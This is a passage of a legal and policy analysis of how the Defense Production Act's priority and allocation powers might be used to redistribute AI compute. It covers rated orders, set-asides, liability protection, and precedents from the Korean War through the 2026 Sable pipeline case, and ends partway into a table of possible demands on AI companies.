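The company has a stronger argument based on the Act itself, which counts services ancillary to the use of products as materials. Most customers rent accelerators, so a President who decides who may rent them controls their distribution even if the chips never move. This argument should persuade a court if the order covers most of the rental market. It is less persuasive for a service whose customers never choose or notice the hardware, such as a finished chatbot.

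The government might instead describe the order as an allocation of data centers, since neither section 101(b) nor the words in parentheses mention facilities. A company could answer that controlling every large data center amounts to controlling the chips inside. If a court accepted the government's description, the finding would have little practical effect on AI compute.

The classification also matters to smaller AI companies. Section 701(e) requires the President, when allocating "any material", to give small businesses a fair share as far as practicable, in proportion to what they normally receive. Emerging small businesses get special consideration. This protection does not mention services, so a start-up would want cloud computing to count as a material.

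A finding takes little effort, so a cautious President would probably make one before any broad reallocation of cloud computing, even if government lawyers thought it unnecessary. Skipping it would give the companies another argument for challenging the order in court, with no obvious benefit to the government unless the facts did not support a finding.

### Whether AI compute is scarce enough

The supply of AI compute can change within months. UBS analysts estimated that buyers of Nvidia's H100 chip waited eight to 11 months in late 2023, but only three to four months by early 2024. Amazon cut its standard price for renting H100s by about 44% in June 2025, but raised the price of reserved blocks of time on the newer H200 by about 15% in January 2026.

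The memory chip market may provide better evidence of scarcity. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold all of its memory production for 2026. In December 2025, Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers. This shows that demand from data centers can disrupt a civilian market. However, the demand came mostly from commercial AI companies, while section 101(b) concerns the disruption that would result from meeting defense needs.

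A finding made in December 2026 would need newer figures than these, including delivery times, order backlogs and rental prices for each kind of chip. The government could demand much of this information from manufacturers and cloud companies under section 705.

A company challenging the finding could argue that computing power isn't scarce because OpenAI, a large buyer, has rapidly obtained much more of it. But a material can become scarcer even as its supply grows, if demand grows faster. SpaceX's rentals to Anthropic and Google are also ambiguous evidence. They show that a large owner had capacity to spare, but also that two of the biggest AI developers wanted more than they had and were willing to rent it from a competitor.

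The Trump administration has accepted bottlenecks as a reason to use the Act even when domestic production is high. The United States produces more crude oil than any other country, yet Trump's October 2026 memo on petroleum cited "constrained financing, long lead times, permitting and infrastructure bottlenecks", according to The Straits Times article *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A President could write much the same about memory chips and about electricity connections for data centers. But the oil memo is weak legal support for a finding about chips because it invoked Title III, which has its own requirements and offers companies money rather than taking away their customers' supplies.

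The government may do best to define the scarce material narrowly. Older chips scattered across many data centers can do a lot of useful work, but training a leading model takes many thousands of recent accelerators connected in one network, and few such clusters exist. A defense program that needed 500,000 H100-equivalents would take only about 3% of the world total in January 2026. By Epoch AI's central estimates, that same amount would be about 42% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, or about 81% of what SpaceXAI was using.

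A narrow definition of computing power would help to show scarcity but make it harder to show disruption of a civilian market. The owners of the largest clusters often use the chips themselves or rent them out for years at a time, so there may be little "normal distribution" to disrupt. But an order to one or two of those owners probably would not need the finding.

The hardship requirement would be the most difficult part of a finding for AI compute generally. The government would need to show that its own demand was large and urgent enough that rated orders would leave many civilian users without computing power they depended on. Long civilian waiting times would not prove this, because a rated order puts the Pentagon ahead of civilian customers. If the Commerce Department was licensing exports of the same chips at the time, the companies would ask why it had not kept those chips in the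 country before allocating computing power.

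## How a presidential decision becomes an order to a data center

Executive Order 13603, which Covington describes as the government's operating manual for the DPA, delegates the President's Title I powers to department heads. Their officials can then place a rated order with a data center or draw up an allocation, mostly under the executive branch's own rules.

### From the White House to the Commerce Department

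The executive order, issued under President Obama, divides the Title I powers by subject. It assigns authority over food to the Secretary of Agriculture, health resources to Health and Human Services, civil transportation to Transportation, water to Defense and energy to Energy. The Secretary of Commerce has authority over "all other materials, services, and facilities", which include chips, data centers and cloud computing because the order doesn't assign them to another department. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, uses these powers through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules in title 15, part 700 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

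Commerce controls computing power, but another department usually has to determine in writing that the program using it supports national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that determination for military production and space, the Secretary of Energy (and now also the Secretary of the Interior) for energy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for everything else. A Pentagon AI model would therefore need a determination from Defense Secretary Hegseth, and a program to protect payment networks would need one from the Secretary of Homeland Security.

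These determinations cover whole programs, and many already exist. Commerce lists them in a schedule, last fully revised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). The schedule includes aircraft, ships and ammunition but has no entry for AI or cloud computing. This omission is a small obstacle, because AI computing could fall under other entries, such as electronic and communications equipment, intelligence and warning systems, critical infrastructure protection and a Defense Department category called "Miscellaneous".

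If two programs need the same cluster of accelerators, Commerce consults the Secretaries who approved the programs, and they decide which need is more urgent. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the President through the national security adviser.

A rated order takes far fewer steps than an allocation. Commerce has authorized five agencies to rate their own orders for approved programs: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government. A Pentagon contracting officer could rent accelerators under a rated order without the President or the Secretary of Commerce knowing about it.

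Commerce starts an allocation by writing a plan. According to *Allocation Actions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the plan must include the written determination, describe the supply problem and the objective, and identify what Commerce will allocate and which suppliers will provide it. It must also give the quantities or percentages, the expected dates and the likely effect on civilian customers. The allocation rules don't require Commerce to publish the plan or show it to the companies.

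The government went through most of this process for battery and tungsten scrap in the summer of 2026. In the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), dated July 30, Trump made the civilian-market finding for recoverable critical minerals, including shredded batteries, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to act. Commerce published an allocation order on August 6, which took effect on August 27, according to *BIS Imposes Critical Minerals Export Restrictions on Black Mass and Tungsten Waste* (Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues, 2026). Sellers of shredded lithium-ion batteries and tungsten scrap must now sell all of it to buyers in the United States unless Commerce grants an exception. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Commerce cited "urgent and compelling circumstances" to skip the usual public comment before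 issuing the order. It invited comments afterward.

Trump made this finding himself, although the Secretary usually makes it and the President approves it. His determination also lets the Secretary designate more minerals "notwithstanding Executive Order 13603", so a President can set aside part of the delegation with a short phrase.

The scrap order took effect four weeks after the finding, which is a fair guide to how fast a determined administration could move on AI compute. But the scrap order was easier to write because it only limits who may buy. An order for cloud computing would have to specify which machines the government wanted, for how long and for whom.

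### The 2026 energy orders

Data centers use so much electricity that a change in the Energy Department's powers could affect them. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (March 2026) changed who can use section 101(c), the provision for maximizing domestic energy supplies. Commerce previously held that power, and Energy's role was to find that the materials, services or facilities in question were critical and essential. The March order let the Secretary of Commerce or the Secretary of Energy use the power without the other. In September the White House issued a second order with the same title, which added the Secretary of the Interior and gave Interior a share of the general Title I authority over energy.

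Neither order mentions data centers, chips or computing, and Commerce keeps its authority over them. The effect on data centers is indirect and could be harmful. Developers of large sites compete with utilities for gas turbines and transformers. If Energy made the findings that section 101(c) requires, it could now put a utility's order for that equipment first without waiting for Commerce.

The Department of Energy has an older and more direct route to AI compute, because it can rate its own orders and its approved programs include atomic energy operations. Its *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order from August, is partly meant to make sure the contractors who manage its sites know about this authority. A nuclear weapons laboratory that needed accelerators for its work could probably buy or rent them with a priority rating, and could have done so before March.

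### How a rated order works

A rated order is a purchase order that must include a priority rating, a specific delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the order is for national defense. "As soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date. These requirements come from the rules as they stood in May 2025, reproduced on CustomsMobile, a trade-compliance site.

The rating combines a symbol for the program, such as A7 for defense electronics, with a priority level, either DO or DX. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both DO and unrated orders. If two orders with the same priority level conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first.

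A company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the government can shorten the deadline to 12 hours if a hazard is imminent, or six hours if it has already occurred. A utility under cyberattack could therefore get an answer from a cloud company the same day if its order carried the right authorization.

The permitted answers depend on the company's situation.

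| Situation | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Customers with unrated orders have already reserved the capacity | Must accept, and displace those customers if necessary |
| The company cannot deliver by the required date | Must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet |
| The order would delay an accepted order of equal or higher priority | Must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet |
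| The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment | May reject |
| The company does not supply the item or perform the service | May reject |
| The company has the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | May reject |
| A private buyer makes the item or performs the service itself | May reject |

The exception for a company's own use matters a lot for AI compute because some of the largest clusters belong to companies that built them to train their own models. A company that had rented out none of its accelerators for two years could reject a rated order for them. Once it rents some out, it has to accept rated orders up to the amount or the share of output it has sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. SpaceX gave up much of this protection when it began renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. Commerce can also direct a company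 to accept an order that it could otherwise refuse.

A rating also passes down the supply chain. If a cloud company needs capacity rented from a specialist such as CoreWeave to fill a rated order, it must put the same rating on its order to the specialist. The rating is harder to use for buying new chips. A supplier can automatically use it for parts that go into a finished product, but an accelerator stays in the data center and the customer receives only its output. The Bureau's 2024 rule gives "computers when not used as production items" as an example of goods for which a supplier may need special permission. A cloud company filling a rated order therefore might need Commerce's approval before it could use the rating to get chips from Nvidia ahead of other customers.

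### When and how Commerce can allocate

Commerce's policy is to use allocation only when rated orders would fall short or be too disruptive. For example, Commerce could use it if the Pentagon needed more accelerators by June than all suppliers together could deliver under rated orders. Allocation would let Commerce restrict other uses as well as move the Pentagon ahead in line. Commerce could also use allocation if rated orders could meet the need only by shutting down a cloud company that many hospitals and banks relied on.

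The eCFR text also requires Commerce to distribute allocation orders equitably among suppliers and bars it from making any supplier give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. This would make it harder for a President to punish one AI company by taking its computing power, though the executive branch could amend the rule.

Commerce can issue three types of allocation order. One of them, the set-aside, requires a company to reserve capacity in anticipation of rated orders. It does not transfer anything to the government, so an agency still has to place an order before it can use the reserved capacity.

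A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it. The rules give the examples of prohibiting a particular use of a facility and diverting it from one purpose to another, which would suit a data center well. Commerce could direct a cloud company to stop one customer's training run and give the cluster to a military project. The scrap order of August 2026 is also a directive.

An allotment sets the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility that someone may use for a specific national defense purpose. Commerce might, for example, allot 5,000 accelerators to a logistics program and 8,000 to a program searching for software flaws. This would help when several defense programs were competing for the same machines. An allotment alone does not require any supplier to deliver, so Commerce would probably combine it with a set-aside or rated orders.

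Companies have far less room to refuse an allocation order than a rated order. Under the rules, a company must accept and comply with every allocation order, and there is no list of grounds for rejection. A company that cannot comply fully must immediately notify Commerce, explain why, and do as much as it can until Commerce changes or cancels the order.

The company can also ask for an adjustment or exception. Commerce has 25 working days, or about five weeks, to respond, and a company that is refused has 45 days to appeal. More than a third of a 90-day order could pass before the company gets its first answer. Rosenbaum and colleagues report that Commerce promised to respond to requests about the scrap order within 14 days, and it can grant temporary relief in the meantime. A company with thousands of displaced cloud customers would want a response at least that fast, and temporary relief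 while it waits.

### A hypothetical 30% set-aside

A hypothetical cloud company has 100,000 accelerators, all in the United States. Customers have reserved 90,000 of them under ordinary unrated contracts, and 10,000 are free. Commerce orders the company to set aside 30% of its accelerators for 90 days, in anticipation of rated orders from the Pentagon.

The set-aside takes 30,000 accelerators for 2,160 hours each, or 64.8 million accelerator-hours. The company can supply 10,000 accelerators from its free capacity and has to take the other 20,000 from customers. Those customers lose 43.2 million accelerator-hours, about 22% of what the company had promised to all its customers.

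Rental prices vary widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price in November 2026 at $5.45 an hour for the newest chips and $1.60 for those released from 2020 through 2023, including the H100. But IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the H100 at $5.97 an hour through Amazon's Capacity Blocks, which customers pay for in advance.

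| Hourly rate | Whole set-aside | Displaced customers' part |
|---|---|---|
| $1.60 (Sarı, chips from 2020–2023) | $103.7 million | $69.1 million |
| $5.45 (Sarı, newest chips) | $353.2 million | $235.4 million |
| $5.97 (IntuitionLabs, Amazon's H100 blocks) | $386.9 million | $257.9 million |

The middle row is the best estimate if the government wants recent chips. It may be somewhat low, because Sarı's newest group includes a gaming card, the RTX 5090, alongside data center chips. It may also be too high, because these are posted prices, and customers who reserve thousands of accelerators for years usually pay less.

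Commerce's allocation rules do not provide for paying the company to reserve the machines. The Pentagon pays only when it places rated orders for them, and it pays the company's normal price. Section 707 of the Act forbids the company to charge more or impose different terms than it does for comparable orders, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says a company does not have to cut its prices for a rated order. The two sides could still disagree about which orders are comparable. The company would point to its price for a 90-day block, while the Pentagon might want the discount a customer gets for signing a three-year contract.

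Whether the company gains or loses money depends on how much of the reserved capacity the Pentagon uses. Suppose that displaced customers stop paying, the 10,000 unused accelerators would otherwise have stayed idle, and everyone pays $5.45 per accelerator-hour. If the Pentagon uses all 30,000 accelerators, the company earns about $118 million more than it would have without the order. If the Pentagon uses 20,000, the company breaks even. If it uses none, the company loses about $235 million. These figures exclude any compensation the Constitution might require the government to pay for the idle machines.

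Commerce could reduce the waste by letting the company rent out reserved accelerators until a rated order arrived. This would work for jobs that can stop and restart easily, but would be of little use to a customer that needed 20,000 accelerators without interruption.

The displaced customers may fare worst. If they had contracts at $3 an hour and had to pay $5.45 elsewhere, replacing all the lost time would cost them about $106 million extra. They might not find replacement time at any price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes renting a large cluster as extremely difficult.

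### The same capacity under a rated order

The Pentagon could instead place a DO-rated order for 30,000 accelerators for 90 days. The company could not use having only 10,000 free as a reason to refuse, because rated orders take priority over unrated ones. Its unrated customers would lose the same 20,000 accelerators either way.

A rated order would, however, commit the government much earlier than a set-aside would. It is a purchase, so the Pentagon would owe about $353 million at the middle rate and would need the funds to pay it. The Pentagon would also have to know what it needed and when, because the rules forbid rated orders for larger quantities or earlier delivery than a program requires. With a set-aside, officials could hold the machines while they decided which projects should get them.

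The company would have more protection under the rated order. It would have 15 working days to respond, and could reject the order if, for example, the company required every customer to pay in advance for a 90-day block and the Pentagon refused. It would also have a paying customer for all 30,000 accelerators.

Commerce's policy favors a rated order over a set-aside here. If a rated order would obtain the capacity, Commerce could not easily say that supply was insufficient. To justify the set-aside, it would have to argue that rated orders would cause a severe and prolonged disruption, which is hard when the set-aside displaces just as many customers. The fairness rule is also a problem, because the set-aside in the example takes 30% from one company and nothing from its competitors.

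A set-aside makes more sense when Commerce spreads it across an industry. If ten companies like this one each reserved 3% of their accelerators, the government would still get 30,000, and every company could supply its share from unused machines. That would suit a program with many small jobs, but not a training run that needed all 30,000 accelerators on one network. In that case, the fairness rule would conflict with the military need.

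### How section 707 protects the company

The 20,000 accelerators in the example belong to the cloud company, but its customers have contracts to use them. Taking them back breaks those contracts, and a customer might sue for the cost of a failed training run. Section 707 gives the company a defense. It begins "No person shall be held liable" and covers damages and penalties for anything a company does or fails to do as a direct or indirect result of complying with a DPA order.

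The protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid. This matters because a company will often have to obey before anyone knows whether the order is lawful. If a judge struck down the set-aside on day 60, customers still could not recover damages for the first 60 days merely because the order was invalid.

A company should do only what the order requires. If the order required 20,000 accelerators and the company took 25,000 from customers, a court might well hold it liable for the other 5,000. The company would also want the order in writing, because section 707 refers to a "rule, regulation, or order". An executive who shifted capacity after an informal call from the Pentagon would probably have a weaker defense.

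Section 707 does not specify who ultimately bears the loss, and it does not commit the government to reimbursing the company or its customers. It mentions only damages and penalties, so a customer that had paid in advance could argue that a refund is neither. A sensible cloud company would probably refund the unused time anyway.

An AI developer that rents its hardware would find it harder to claim protection under section 707, because the government would not have ordered it to do anything. For example, Anthropic might lose part of a rented cluster and then fail to deliver a service it had promised to its own customers. The section's wording would give it a good argument, because it covers indirect results and "no person" is broad. The original 1950 text protected a person for acts resulting from "his compliance", and Congress deleted "his" in 1952. The most natural reading of the change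 is that one company's compliance can excuse another company's failure. But the developer would still have to prove that the order caused the failure and that it could not have kept its promise with its remaining computing power.

### Gaps in the rules

Commerce's rules have no provisions specific to computing. An order for 30% of a company's capacity could mean 30% of its chips, its electricity or its total processing speed, and these can differ widely if the company owns several generations of chips. A company that could choose which machines to reserve would have an incentive to offer its oldest ones, scattered across many sites. A useful order would need to specify the type of chip, the number that must share one network, and the storage and technical support that come with them.

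Commerce can add such details without new legislation. For the scrap order, it added temporary provisions to its rules and identified the materials by a definition and four trade codes. It also asked for comments on this framework, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Drafting an equivalent for cloud computing would take more technical work, though officials could borrow measures of computing power from export controls or from Biden's reporting order.

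The rules also exclude certain communications services, which a separate executive order on emergency communications covers. A set-aside could reserve the accelerators in two data centers but might not reserve the outside fiber lines that connect them. The ban on rationing at the retail level would probably protect someone who rents a single GPU with a credit card from a direct limit on use, but not from losing that GPU because Commerce had reserved the whole data center.

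The largest gap is capacity abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security says priority ratings have no legal authority outside the United States. The Pentagon has arrangements with 16 countries that let it request priority delivery from their companies, and Canada has a separate one. The 16 include South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung are based, so the Pentagon can request priority delivery of memory chips. Taiwan, the source of most advanced accelerators, was not on the list the Bureau published in 2024.

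An American company's data center abroad is a harder case. The government could argue that it was giving an order to a company in Virginia, even though the machines were in Finland. The company would answer that the order had no more force in Finland than a priority rating has, and that Finnish law or its contracts with Finnish customers prevented it from complying. Commerce avoided this problem in its scrap order by covering only people and companies located in the United States.

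Foreign capacity would change the effect of a set-aside even if Commerce never tried to use it. Suppose that 40,000 of the hypothetical company's 100,000 accelerators were abroad. A 30% set-aside of its American machines would take 18,000. If Commerce instead based the 30% on the worldwide total but took all the machines from American data centers, it would take 30,000 of the 60,000 there, or half. The company could reduce the disruption by moving some displaced customers to its foreign sites, if it had room and those customers could lawfully send their data overseas.

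## How the allocation power has been used since 1950

The government used the allocation power most heavily during the Korean War, then hardly at all until 2020. It has used the power at least twice in 2026, but has never publicly used it for computing.

### Steel, copper and aluminum, 1951–53

In the first months of the Korean War, officials relied mainly on priority ratings. But agencies could rate orders for more metal than the mills could produce, so companies with rated orders still had to wait. On July 1, 1951, the government began rationing steel, copper and aluminum under the Controlled Materials Plan, which followed a World War II system of the same name. The National Production Authority, an agency in the Commerce Department, ran the plan through published regulations under Title I.

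In 1951 the United States produced about 105 million short tons of steel and 840,000 of aluminum, and mined about 930,000 of copper. Almost every manufacturer needed at least one of these metals, so by allocating them the government could influence the output of whole industries without telling each factory what to make.

Every quarter, manufacturers reported how much metal they needed. Federal agencies added up the requests for the programs they represented, which included civilian industries as well as the armed forces. Mobilization officials compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a share, which it divided among manufacturers. A tractor maker that asked for 1,000 tons of steel might get an allotment of 700. It could pass 200 tons of the allotment to its axle supplier and order the other 500 from a mill. The allotment gave the tractor maker only the right to buy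 the steel.

Car production gives some idea of how rationing affected civilians. American factories built about 6.7 million cars in 1950, 5.3 million in 1951 and 4.3 million in 1952. Rationing caused only part of the decline. A long steel strike also reduced output in 1952, after the Supreme Court rejected Truman's seizure of the mills.

Congress had expected the government to use the power this way. *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (Dodge and Tucker, 2026) quotes the Senate report on the 1950 bill, which listed many possible uses. These included stopping production of an item to save materials, switching an industry from one product to another, allocating factories, transport and fuel, and sending materials to utilities and other essential civilian users. The senators expected military demand to take much of the country's steel, and wanted officials to divide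 the rest in the way that caused the least hardship.

The plan ended in June 1953, and a smaller system for military and atomic energy orders replaced it. Dodge and Tucker write that courts have repeatedly upheld Title I's powers, but we can learn little about rationing from the cases they cite. These include a 1955 contract dispute, a prosecution for hoarding masks, and suits against the meat company Tyson Foods. None involved a company trying to stop the government from giving that company's capacity to somebody else.

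### The long disuse

Baker found in 2021 that the executive branch appeared not to have used the allocation power since the Korean War, except to designate civilian aircraft for emergency military use through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines in the fleet promise planes and crews to the military in return for a share of its ordinary business. They fly their usual routes until the military calls on them, as it did in 1990 before the Gulf War. Because airlines join voluntarily, the fleet is weak evidence that the government could make a cloud company take part in a similar reserve of accelerators.

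The allocation power probably fell into disuse mainly because the priority power was enough. The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year, by Baker's count, and after the Korean War suppliers could usually fill such orders first without leaving civilians short. During the 1973 oil crisis, the worst civilian shortage of the period, Congress passed a separate law to allocate petroleum.

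Baker's two other explanations are that presidents may hesitate to use the allocation clause because it is so broad, and that companies often cooperate when they know the government could compel them. He thinks the Biden administration got most of what it wanted on COVID vaccines through consultation and rated orders, which he calls "soft" allocation.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) expressly used the allocation power in April 2020 to control exports of protective equipment, so Baker's finding needs correcting. The government therefore went about 67 years without using the Act for civilian rationing.

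### California gas in 2001

During California's energy crisis, soaring wholesale prices left the utility Pacific Gas & Electric short of money, and six natural gas suppliers threatened to stop selling to it. On January 19, 2001, his last full day in office, President Clinton invoked the DPA, and the government required 27 suppliers to keep delivering on previously agreed terms. President Bush extended the orders into early February.

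The government required suppliers to accept contracts and give them priority here, but it did not ration gas. Baker attributes the orders to section 101(c), the energy provision. The government also pointed out that military bases and NASA facilities depended on the supply, a reason that fits section 101(a) better.

The gas kept flowing, although PG&E filed for bankruptcy in April. No court appears to have ruled on the orders before they expired. An equivalent order for AI compute might require a cloud company to keep serving a developer that seemed unable to pay, if the military depended on that developer's models.

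### Protective equipment in 2020

The 2020 export rule was a real use of the allocation power. It covered several kinds of respirators, surgical masks and surgical gloves. Customs officers held export shipments while FEMA decided whether to let them leave the country, keep them for sale in the United States or buy them with a rated order. President Trump had already made the civilian-market finding for protective equipment. FEMA issued the rule for four months, then extended it until June 2021.

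Under a large exception to the rule, a manufacturer that had sold at least 80% of its American output of an item domestically over the previous year could keep filling its continuing export contracts. The strongest resistance came from Canada and from the mask maker 3M, which warned that ending its exports to Canada and Latin America would have humanitarian consequences. In April 2020, 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, and the administration let it keep supplying those markets.

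Most other pandemic uses of Title I relied on the priority power. Baker counts 18 times in the second half of 2020 when the Trump administration used that power to send raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments.

Trump's April 2020 order on meatpacking is harder to classify. It authorized the Secretary of Agriculture to use Title I to keep plants open during COVID outbreaks. Dodge and Tucker treat it as a command to produce, but Baker doubts whether the government compelled the plants. The meat industry had asked for the order, so it is poor evidence of what happens when a company resists.

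### The Sable Offshore order

In March 2026 the Energy Department ordered Sable Offshore, a Houston oil company, to restart a pipeline in California. The order is the most useful modern precedent for cloud computing because it covers a service that a private company provides with its own equipment.

Sable owns three oil platforms off Santa Barbara and the pipeline system that takes their oil inland. The onshore pipeline burst in 2015, when another company owned it, and spilled about 142,000 gallons. A 2020 consent decree, a settlement that a federal court enforces, barred anyone from restarting the line without approval from California's State Fire Marshal. Sable bought the system from ExxonMobil in 2024. The Fire Marshal's office rejected Sable's restart application in October 2025, saying the company had not finished the necessary repairs.

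Sable then asked the Energy Department to order it to operate. The California Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the company was short of capital and desperate for revenue. Dodge and Tucker add that its chief executive is a longtime donor to Trump.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026) on March 13, while the war with Iran was pushing up fuel prices. The order required Sable to "immediately prioritize and allocate" transport through the pipeline and to start performing any current or future contracts for that transport. Anyone shipping oil from the field had to use the pipeline, up to its capacity, before using trucks, ships or other pipelines. The order has no end date and no government buyer, and it leaves Sable and its private customers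 to negotiate their own contracts.

The order cites section 101(c) and section 101(a) without specifying a clause of 101(a), and it uses language from both of that section's clauses. Its instruction to accept and perform contracts follows the compelled-acceptance language in the first clause, and its instruction to allocate transport services comes from the second. Wright used one sentence, with no figures on supply, to make the findings that section 101(c) requires. He made no civilian-market finding, which was reasonable for an order about one pipeline.

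Ten days earlier, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had given the legal reasons for such an order in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026). Baker had wanted that office to explain how far the allocation power goes. The office interpreted it very broadly. It concluded that the power to allocate services includes the power to allocate productive capacity, and with it "the authority to compel production, not just to allocate materials that already exist."

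The opinion also concluded that a DPA order can override conflicting state law, and that the President could tell Sable to disregard such laws. Title III lets the government make some investments "without regard to the limitations of existing law", but Title I has no such clause. The office therefore argued that the power to override state law is implied, citing the liability protection in section 707 as support.

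The Act must imply some power to override state law, as Dodge and Tucker accept, because every rated order interferes with state contract law. It is much less clear that Congress also meant to displace environmental permits and property rights. Wright's order does not list any state laws that it overrides, so the government had to argue that the order conflicted with them.

### The Sable lawsuits

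Sable restarted the pipeline on March 14, the day after the order, even though a state court had forbidden this without the required approvals. Judge Donna Geck of the Santa Barbara County Superior Court kept that injunction in place on March 17. The Los Angeles Times' *California judge rebukes Trump-backed plan that bypasses state authority in oil pipeline* (2026) reported that she refused to lift it on April 17, holding that a company subject to a DPA order must still obey other laws. Oil continued to flow through the pipeline after that ruling.

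California sued Wright in federal court at the end of March, claiming that the order violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the separation of powers and the Tenth Amendment. Sable was also suing Santa Barbara County over permits. Judge Dolly Gee dismissed that suit on July 14 but left Sable free to try again. Goldberg (2026) reports in *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* that Gee saw no evidence of existing contracts that would have to give way to priority contracts under the order, and that she disagreed with Sable's argument that it didn't need any. She did not decide whether the DPA overrides local permits.

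Judge Stephen Wilson took a much broader view in California's case on August 19. He refused to block the order and held that the DPA "implicitly provides authority to preempt state law." According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. Wright*, Wilson replaced the State Fire Marshal with a federal pipeline agency as the regulator under the consent decree, and declared that California's parks department could not sue to stop Sable from operating the pipeline in compliance with the order.

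Wilson did not rule entirely in Sable's favor. He kept the safety requirements in the state's waivers, though a federal agency now enforces them, and fined Sable $1.449 million for violating the consent decree. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*, he wrote that the company had done so "without justification". The Justice Department had said a DPA order could displace sanctions for violating a consent decree that conflicts with it. The fine suggests that a company should not rely on that advice to ignore a court order.

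The two federal judges seem to disagree partly about which power the order used. Gee discussed the DPA as a law about contracts, which suits the priority clause. Wilson called Wright's order an allocation order, and the allocation clause does not mention contracts. Wilson has the better argument on that point. But "allocate" ordinarily means dividing something among possible users, and restarting an idle pipeline for its owner's benefit stretches that meaning. A government order changing who uses data center machines that are already running would not have that problem.

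California appealed to the Ninth Circuit the day after Wilson's ruling, and the appeal was still pending in November. Twenty other states have filed briefs supporting California, according to *Environmental Groups Oppose Trump Administration Order Facilitating Restart of Failed Oil Pipeline* (2026), a press release in the Santa Barbara Independent. In it, a lawyer for the Environmental Defense Center warns that Wright's approach would let federal officials override state law for data centers too. Legal experts told Goldberg they could not recall a federal appeals court ever deciding whether the DPA overrides state laws on energy projects, so Wilson's ruling may not last.

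The order has had mixed results. Sable sold about 38,000 barrels of oil a day in July, though the pipeline can carry about 200,000. In the fall, the Chevron refinery that had been processing all of Sable's oil stopped buying it because of maintenance. On November 9 Sable warned that its revenue might not last through the year, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Red Flag for Sable Offshore as Chevron Refinery That Processes Its Oil* (2026). The government could order Sable to move oil, but it had not bought the oil or ordered a refinery to take it.

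### Energy spending under Title III

Journalists often write that a President has "invoked the Defense Production Act" without specifying which part. Several energy actions in 2026 used Title III, so they are not precedents for rationing.

Trump signed five Title III determinations for the Energy Secretary on April 20. On October 22 he signed a memorandum for the Defense Secretary covering oil production, refineries, pipelines, storage and marine terminals. It names no projects or amounts. Its petroleum findings repeat the April wording exactly, according to National Law Review's *President Finds Petroleum Capacity Essential to National Defense Under the DPA*. The memorandum also waives some of the usual steps before the government commits money, including separate notice to Congress of each action.

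The administration said the October action would lower fuel prices, though experts were skeptical, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

### What the precedents offer for AI compute

An order redistributing cloud computing would cover a service, use equipment that a private company already owned, and take capacity from one private user to give to another. These features matter when looking for a precedent. The table includes the August 2026 order on battery and tungsten scrap.

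| Use | Title I power | Did it cover a service? | Effect on other private users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Materials Plan, 1951–53 | Allocation, alongside priority | No, metals | Some manufacturers got less so that others could have more |
| California gas, 2001 | Priority and compelled acceptance | Mainly a commodity | Suppliers could not cut off PG&E to sell elsewhere |
| Protective equipment, 2020–21 | Allocation | No, finished goods | Foreign buyers lost supplies to American ones |
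| Sable pipeline, 2026 | Both clauses of section 101(a), and section 101(c) | Yes, oil transport | No pipeline customer lost capacity |
| Battery and tungsten scrap, 2026 | Allocation | No, scrap | Foreign buyers lost supplies to American ones |

None of these orders had all three features. The Sable order is the best precedent for the first two. Pipeline transport resembles rented computing, since the owner keeps the equipment and customers pay to use its capacity. But the pipeline had been idle for more than a decade, so Sable did not have to displace any customers. A busy cloud company would have to interrupt service to existing ones.

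The Controlled Materials Plan is the best precedent for moving capacity between private users. Officials decided how much metal each industry could have, including industries that made nothing for the military. A President who wanted to shift computing time from AI developers to hospitals could cite the plan and the Senate report's approval of supplying essential civilian users. The precedent is weaker for moving accelerators from one AI developer to a competitor, because the plan mainly divided supplies among programs and industries. The plan also rationed mostly new metal, so a steel mill could send its next shipment to a different buyer without taking back earlier deliveries. A cloud company would have to interrupt a lease with months or years left.

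Sable and the meat industry wanted their orders, and 3M negotiated a compromise within days. Nvidia, Microsoft or Google could afford to fight an order for years and might do so.

However, federal agencies have long claimed that the allocation power covers services already in use. In a 2012 rulemaking cited by Dodge and Tucker, the Transportation Department said it could require the country's bus companies to dedicate 40% of their fleets to an emergency. The rulemaking came years before anyone proposed allocating AI compute, and it described what the department could do, not an order it had issued. Such a requirement would be very similar to a 30% set-aside of accelerators, because the companies would keep their buses but many of their regular passengers would have to find another way to travel.

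## Which demands on AI companies the power would support

No past order closely matches a redistribution of AI compute, but some demands would require a much broader reading of the Act than others. The table ranks six demands, starting with the one courts would be most likely to uphold.

| Demand | Power the President would use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
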